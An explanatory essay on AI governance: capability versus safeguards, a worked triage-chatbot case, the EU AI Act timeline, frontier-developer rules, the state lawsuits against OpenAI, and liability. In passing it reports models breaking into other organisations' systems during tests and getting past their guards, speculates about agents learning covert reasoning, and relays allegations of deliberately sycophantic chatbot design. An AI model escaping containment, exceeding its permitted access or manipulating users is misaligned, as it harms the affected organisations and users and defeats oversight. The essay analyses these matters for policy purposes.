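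In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly models could improve at cyberattacks. They still consider the incidents mainly a security problem, and believe that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they no longer treat control as a solved problem. They expect it to keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in research, build usable tools and change how they are run.

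In their most recent position, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give capability a larger role than the 2024 title might suggest. They call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will still limit how fast it transforms society. For example, a model might find promising drugs in a week, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and his colleagues want to ask whether trials can safely become faster, rather than assume that AI will remove such obstacles or that the obstacles should stay as they are.

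They favour many kinds of defence against risk, of which alignment is only one. They think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that anyone can rely on keeping such models from people who would misuse them.

The bottleneck argument applies better to benefits than to some harms. A hospital has to buy a system, train its staff and satisfy regulators before a model can help patients, but a criminal can use a model to attack that hospital without doing any of this. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this point for cyberattacks. They say cyberattacks have unusual properties that let agents carry them out autonomously, and they think advances in AI might soon give attackers an advantage over defenders. Resilience is still a sensible response, since a hospital with good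 backups suffers less from any attack, but organisations build it at the slow pace the bottleneck argument describes.

Many AI safety researchers disagree with Kapoor and Narayanan about alignment. As the two describe it, these researchers expect that agents will learn to reason covertly, alignment will get harder, and incidents will become much more damaging. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Booth that companies need better containment but should also prepare for best practice not being enough. If he is right, relying on good governance of ever stronger models will fail at some level of capability, which makes slowing their development more attractive.

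Other critics think the authors concede too much to the technology. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), a talk for a series on AI in education, the writer Audrey Watters rejects the label "normal". Kapoor and colleagues, however, criticize people who treat existing institutions as fixed and insist that technology fit around them. They accept that delay can provide useful time, but say that preserving the status quo for its own sake blocks improvements, citing opposition to self-driving cars as an example.

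### Dividing the harm between two causes

Evidence alone may never settle whether capability or governance matters more, as an invented example shows. Suppose we measure the harm that a weak model and a strong model each do in a year, both with good safeguards and oversight and with none.

| | Guarded use | Unguarded use |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 1 | 2 |
| Strong model | 3 | 30 |

Replacing a weak model that has safeguards with a strong model that has none adds 29 units of harm. If the company upgrades the model first, the upgrade adds 2 units and removing the safeguards adds 27, so poor governance seems to account for 93 per cent of the increase. If it removes the safeguards first, the removal adds 1 unit and the upgrade adds 28, so capability seems to account for 97 per cent. The share attributed to each factor therefore depends on the order of the changes, even though the total increase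 is the same.

The upgrade by itself adds 2 units, and removing the guards by itself adds 1. The other 26 units appear only when a strong model is also unguarded. Averaging the two orders would assign 15 units to capability and 14 to governance, but that split hides this interaction, which is the most important fact in the table.

In this table, the strong model triples the harm in guarded use, and removing the guards doubles it for the weak model. If the two effects simply multiplied, the last cell would be 6, not 30. Even if they did multiply, the share of the differences in harm attributed to each factor would depend on which cases a researcher compares. Suppose harm equals capability times exposure, where exposure is how much a setting lets a model do damage. A researcher who studies many companies using similar models, with capabilities from 9 to 10 and exposures from 1 to 10, will correctly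 find that exposure explains nearly all the differences in harm. Another who holds exposure fixed and tests models with capabilities from 1 to 10 will, also correctly, find that capability explains all of them.

Much of the disagreement is between studies that varied different factors. Jiao and colleagues, who classed most AI incidents involving children as deployment failures, looked at many different uses but could record only harms that existing models were able to cause. The AI Security Institute compared models on the same network. Neither study could have found that the factor it barely varied was the main one.

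A company that already has a strong, unguarded model can reduce its yearly harm from 30 to 3 by adding guards, or to 2 by going back to the weak model. Guards will often be the better choice, because they keep most of the strong model's benefits. But guards sometimes fail. If they fail 10 per cent of the time, the expected harm is 5.7 for the strong model (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 30) and 1.1 for the weak one. If the strong model is capable enough to get past its guards half the time, its expected harm rises to 16.5. The OpenAI incident suggests that models can get past their guards, in which case capability raises harm partly by making governance less effective.

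Capability can also make governance more effective, since companies can use strong models to find and fix weaknesses in their own networks. Willison thinks the attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence so far that unequal access to such models is making software harder to secure. For some harms, capability hardly matters, because even a model that predicted medical costs perfectly would have passed over sick Black patients.

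The institute could get the missing figures for cyberattacks by running the Zero Energy test again on the same network with the models' safeguards on, with a security team on watch, and with both. The existing results cover only runs with neither protection, in which GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and the two newer models succeeded in every completed run. If GPT-6.2 Astra still succeeded most of the time against an alert security team, the case for limiting capability would be much stronger. If it almost never did, most of the danger would be to companies without such a team.

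## Should rules apply to models, uses or developers?

Lawmakers who want to prevent harm from AI can regulate the models, their uses, or the companies that build the most capable models. An invented case shows why the choice matters. A clinic in the EU subscribes to a general chatbot and adapts it for triage (deciding how urgently each patient needs care) by writing a system prompt and connecting it to the clinic's appointment calendar. The clinic then puts the chatbot on its website. One evening, a 61-year-old woman with diabetes tells the chatbot that her jaw aches and that she feels sweaty and tired. The chatbot books her an appointment for three days later. She is having a heart attack, and nobody at the clinic reads her message until morning.

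The developer might know from its own tests that the model often gives advice before it has asked enough questions. The clinic has a record of the woman's diabetes, which makes a heart attack without chest pain more likely, and it knows that nobody reads messages at night. The woman knows when the ache began, but she doesn't know that it matters. If a rule puts the whole duty on one of them, that party will lack information that another has.

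### What each kind of rule can reach

A rule on models applies to the developer however the model is later used. It might require the developer to test the model for safety, filter its training data or make it refuse certain requests. One change then protects people in every deployment, including those regulators don't know about. Regulating models makes sense where users intend harm, because criminals won't carry out the risk assessments that a rule on uses might require. It also makes sense where the output is itself the harm, as with sexual images of children.

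But developers can't see most of the places where people use their models, which is the core of the argument that safety is "not a model property". The developer couldn't have learned from any test of the model that the clinic's staff go home at six, although testing the chatbot's medical advice might have led the developer to make it ask more questions.

A rule on uses applies to anyone who uses AI for a listed purpose, such as hiring or triage, however simple the software. It could cover Amsterdam's welfare model and the hospital algorithm that predicted costs, both of which a rule aimed at dangerous capabilities would miss. US federal agencies already work under such a rule. The Biden administration told them to assess each use of AI that affects people's rights or safety, and the Trump administration reissued the guidance in 2025. Such rules work only if people disclose what they are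 doing and lawmakers have thought of the use in advance.

A rule on developers applies to a company because of its size or the kind of work it does. It can cover the security of the company's computers, its experiments on unreleased models and the way its staff report problems. It can do little about staffing at a clinic that uses the model, and a rule based on size will miss a small company with a dangerous model.

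Whatever the rules target, reducing a hazard (something that could lead to harm) does not always reduce the harm. Suppose another clinic with the same chatbot receives 40 messages about emergencies a year. The chatbot wrongly marks 4 as non-urgent, but a nurse who reads the messages marked non-urgent catches 3 of them, so one emergency goes unnoticed. The developer then improves the model so that it misses only 2, and the clinic decides it no longer needs the nurse. Two emergencies a year now go unnoticed instead of one, although the model makes half as many mistakes.

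A regulator could start from the harm and identify everyone who could prevent or limit it. For sexual images made without consent, the people who assemble training data can remove real images of this kind, and developers can block models from generating new ones. Neither step removes images that are already circulating, so the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 US law, requires platforms to take them down when a victim notifies them. Rules on data, models and platforms each address a different part of the problem.

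The regulator also has to decide who does the assessing. Abbott and Snidal (2009), who studied labour and environmental standards, say that good standard-setting needs independence, representativeness, expertise and operational capacity. AI companies have plenty of expertise and operational capacity, but they are not independent and don't represent the patients. Some scholars argue that companies must assess themselves because governments lack the staff and knowledge to do it. That is a fair argument for letting companies run the tests, but a less persuasive one for letting them decide how many missed emergencies are acceptable, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

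### How the EU AI Act combines them

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide that its research service updated in October 2026, explains that the EU AI Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Most of the duties for systems apply to those the Act classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients.

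The same chatbot is therefore not high-risk when it drafts the clinic's newsletter, but it probably is when it sorts patients by urgency. If a patient who messaged the clinic then had a heart attack, the clinic would find it hard to argue that answering messages on a website is not *emergency* triage.

Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, however the models are used. They must document the model, publish a summary of its training content and give information to companies that build on it. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including testing, security measures and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100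 billion parameters would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The operation count is a proxy for capability, and a developer who finds a more efficient training method can build a more capable model without crossing the threshold.

The clinic has not trained a model, but it may still have to meet a provider's obligations. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) lists three ways a deployer can take on these obligations: putting its own name on someone else's system, substantially modifying it, or repurposing it for a high-risk use. Under Article 25 of the Act, the first two apply to systems that are already high-risk. The third would apply to the clinic, which would have to manage the system's risks, keep logs, arrange for human oversight and show that the triage was accurate enough.

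Article 25 also requires the original provider to supply information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. If the developer's terms of service include such a ban, the clinic could have to prove accuracy without a right to see most of the developer's test results. The clinic could still ask for the underlying model's general documentation. Many small clinics would probably give up and buy a finished triage product from a company that accepts the provider's role, which might be the best result for patients.

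### Late rules for uses, earlier rules for models

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but in May 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed them.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, without fines for their providers |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement |
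| December 2, 2026 | Prohibitions added by the Omnibus |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

One reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law, but without one it has to work out for itself what "accurate enough" means. According to the European Parliament, the bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

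Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the EU has only given itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic. If she is right, the clinic will face the same difficulties in December 2027 that it would have faced in 2026. The delay is also bad for patients, because clinics can keep using chatbots for triage in the meantime. If the triage software counts as a medical device, the wait under the AI Act could last until August 2028, although medical-device law already applies.

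Enforcement against general-purpose models did start on time. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from a provider, evaluate its model, and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could ask how the developer handles systemic risks, but a heart attack missed at one clinic is not a systemic risk, so these powers would be of little use to the woman with the aching jaw.

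### Rules on development itself

Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether the exclusion covers the 2026 incidents in which models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, because the companies whose models were involved had not planned to test them in real-world conditions.

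Two articles from October 2026 argue that the law should cover this stage. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) uses the testing incidents as its example, because a rule about release would have come too late to prevent them.

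MacCarthy and Beier argue that companies can't ensure that the models they test will behave as intended, or that a test environment will contain a sufficiently capable model. They add that a company that postpones dangerous experiments until control methods improve may lose permanently to one that doesn't. They compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. They want policymakers to oversee the development of scientifically based protocols for AI research that would bind every company at once.

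Kapoor and Narayanan would dispute the second step, since they believe known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. If they are right, the case for regulation is still fairly strong, because a company failed to use those methods and a legal duty to use them would be an ordinary safety rule. The disagreement does affect how strict the rule should be. Requiring better test environments would be enough if they work, but not if a stronger model can escape from the best one available.

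### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed rules for both development and release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, starts from the premise that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. He opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants from legislation:

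- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use a new one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own capabilities without human involvement.
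- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The speed limit might be a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next one. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) gives its length as 60 to 90 days. The power to block training and internal use goes well beyond a rule about products. Anthropic's earlier framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, emphasised a power to block or deter deployment.

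David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. If the required audits cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, they would take 0.05 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and 25 per cent at one that earns $20 million. The large company could afford the rule and may welcome the burden it puts on the small one.

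Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft used the same threshold as the EU, 10²⁵ operations, and that Sacks expected it to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually. He has a point about fixed thresholds. If the price of computing fell by 30 per cent a year, a training run that costs $20 million today would cost about $3.4 million in five years, and many more companies could afford one.

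A second condition, based on a developer's revenue or spending, could protect start-ups. According to the website besthub.dev, Anthropic's earlier framework would have covered only developers that also had AI revenue above $500 million or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. But this would also exempt a small company that stole a very capable model or copied one from a larger company.

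Other critics think Anthropic asked for too little. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the October draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and thinks it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. Amodei agrees that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one company that defects can put the public at risk.

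*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. Either a shared fear or a shared interest could explain this, so it is more useful to ask whom each proposal would burden than to ask about motives. A waiting period for much stronger models would mainly delay the leading companies, which is hard to reconcile with regulatory capture. A limit on the whole industry's speed might instead keep those companies ahead. Sacks is right to worry about where the threshold lies, who licenses the testers and how a company can appeal.

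Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any bill they passed.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

American states are suing OpenAI without waiting for a federal law. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued the company, each in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. The eight suits rely on consumer protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). These laws long predate chatbots and apply to how a company designs and sells a product, not to how capable the product is.

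The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the alleged harms, which include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage violence and suicide. The states say the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ also misleadingly suggested that it was safe. They further allege that OpenAI deliberately used sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion to keep people using the product. Iowa has added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which could extend the case to conduct before release.

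OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also reports that the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, with stronger guardrails and parental controls. OpenAI says it wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". The courts have not yet ruled on the allegations. The new protections may help OpenAI show that it takes safety seriously, but they are weak evidence of whether its earlier claims were true.

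A consumer protection case has a practical advantage over a rule on models because the state can compare what the company promised with what the product did, without having to explain how the model works. A similar strategy won $942 million from Meta, so such cases can also be expensive for a company. But they do not establish how safe a chatbot should be, and a company could reduce its legal risk by promising less without changing the product.

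### Who would be liable for the missed emergency?

If the woman survived, she would probably sue the clinic first. Clinics owe their patients reasonable care, and this one used a chatbot to handle urgent messages during hours when nobody was checking them. The AI Act does not provide for compensation, so she would rely on her own country's law.

She might also sue the developer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. It can also treat a business that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. A court would have to decide whether adding a system prompt and a calendar amounts to a substantial modification. The developer would point to any terms that forbade medical triage, but that defence would look weak if its sales staff had been recommending the chatbot to clinics.

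| Approach | Who has the duty | What it might have changed | Why it might have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on models | Developer | The chatbot asks about other symptoms and her medical history | The developer doesn't know how the clinic works |
| Rule on uses | Clinic | A nurse reads messages in the evening | In the EU, not in force until December 2027 or later |
| Rule on frontier developers | Developer | Very little | It concerns much larger dangers |
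| Liability | Whoever is at fault | Both take more care, for fear of paying | It works only if they expect to lose in court |

To decide who should have prevented the harm, a court could compare what prevention would have cost each party. The clinic receives 20,000 messages a year, and the chatbot wrongly marks 4 emergencies as non-urgent. If a nurse needs two minutes per message and costs €30 an hour, reading them all costs €20,000 a year. The nurse catches 3 of the 4, at about €6,700 each. If the developer could halve the misses by spending €2 million on retraining, and 1,000 such clinics used the chatbot, retraining would prevent 2,000 misses in the first year, at €1,000 each. If this were the only clinic, each prevented miss would cost €1 million. So the developer's responsibility depends partly on how many clinics use its chatbot for triage, which the developer can find out far more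 easily than any clinic can.

Amodei wants AI companies to be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. He adds, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company from being sued. In the triage case, a court might assign 70 per cent of the fault to the clinic and 30 per cent to the developer. If damages were €1 million, the clinic would pay €700,000 and the developer €300,000. This would give the clinic a reason to hire the nurse and the developer a reason to retrain the model.

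To get that far, the woman has to show what the chatbot told her and why. A rule on uses can make this easier, because the logs that the AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep would also be evidence in her case. Until December 2027 at the earliest, she may have to rely on whatever records the clinic and the developer happened to keep.

Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability alone is not enough. One reason is that a court can't collect more than a company has. If a developer worth €50 billion caused €500 billion of damage, it would bear at most a tenth of the cost, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to prevent the accident. The damages for a missed heart attack are far smaller, and the clinic's insurer could pay them.
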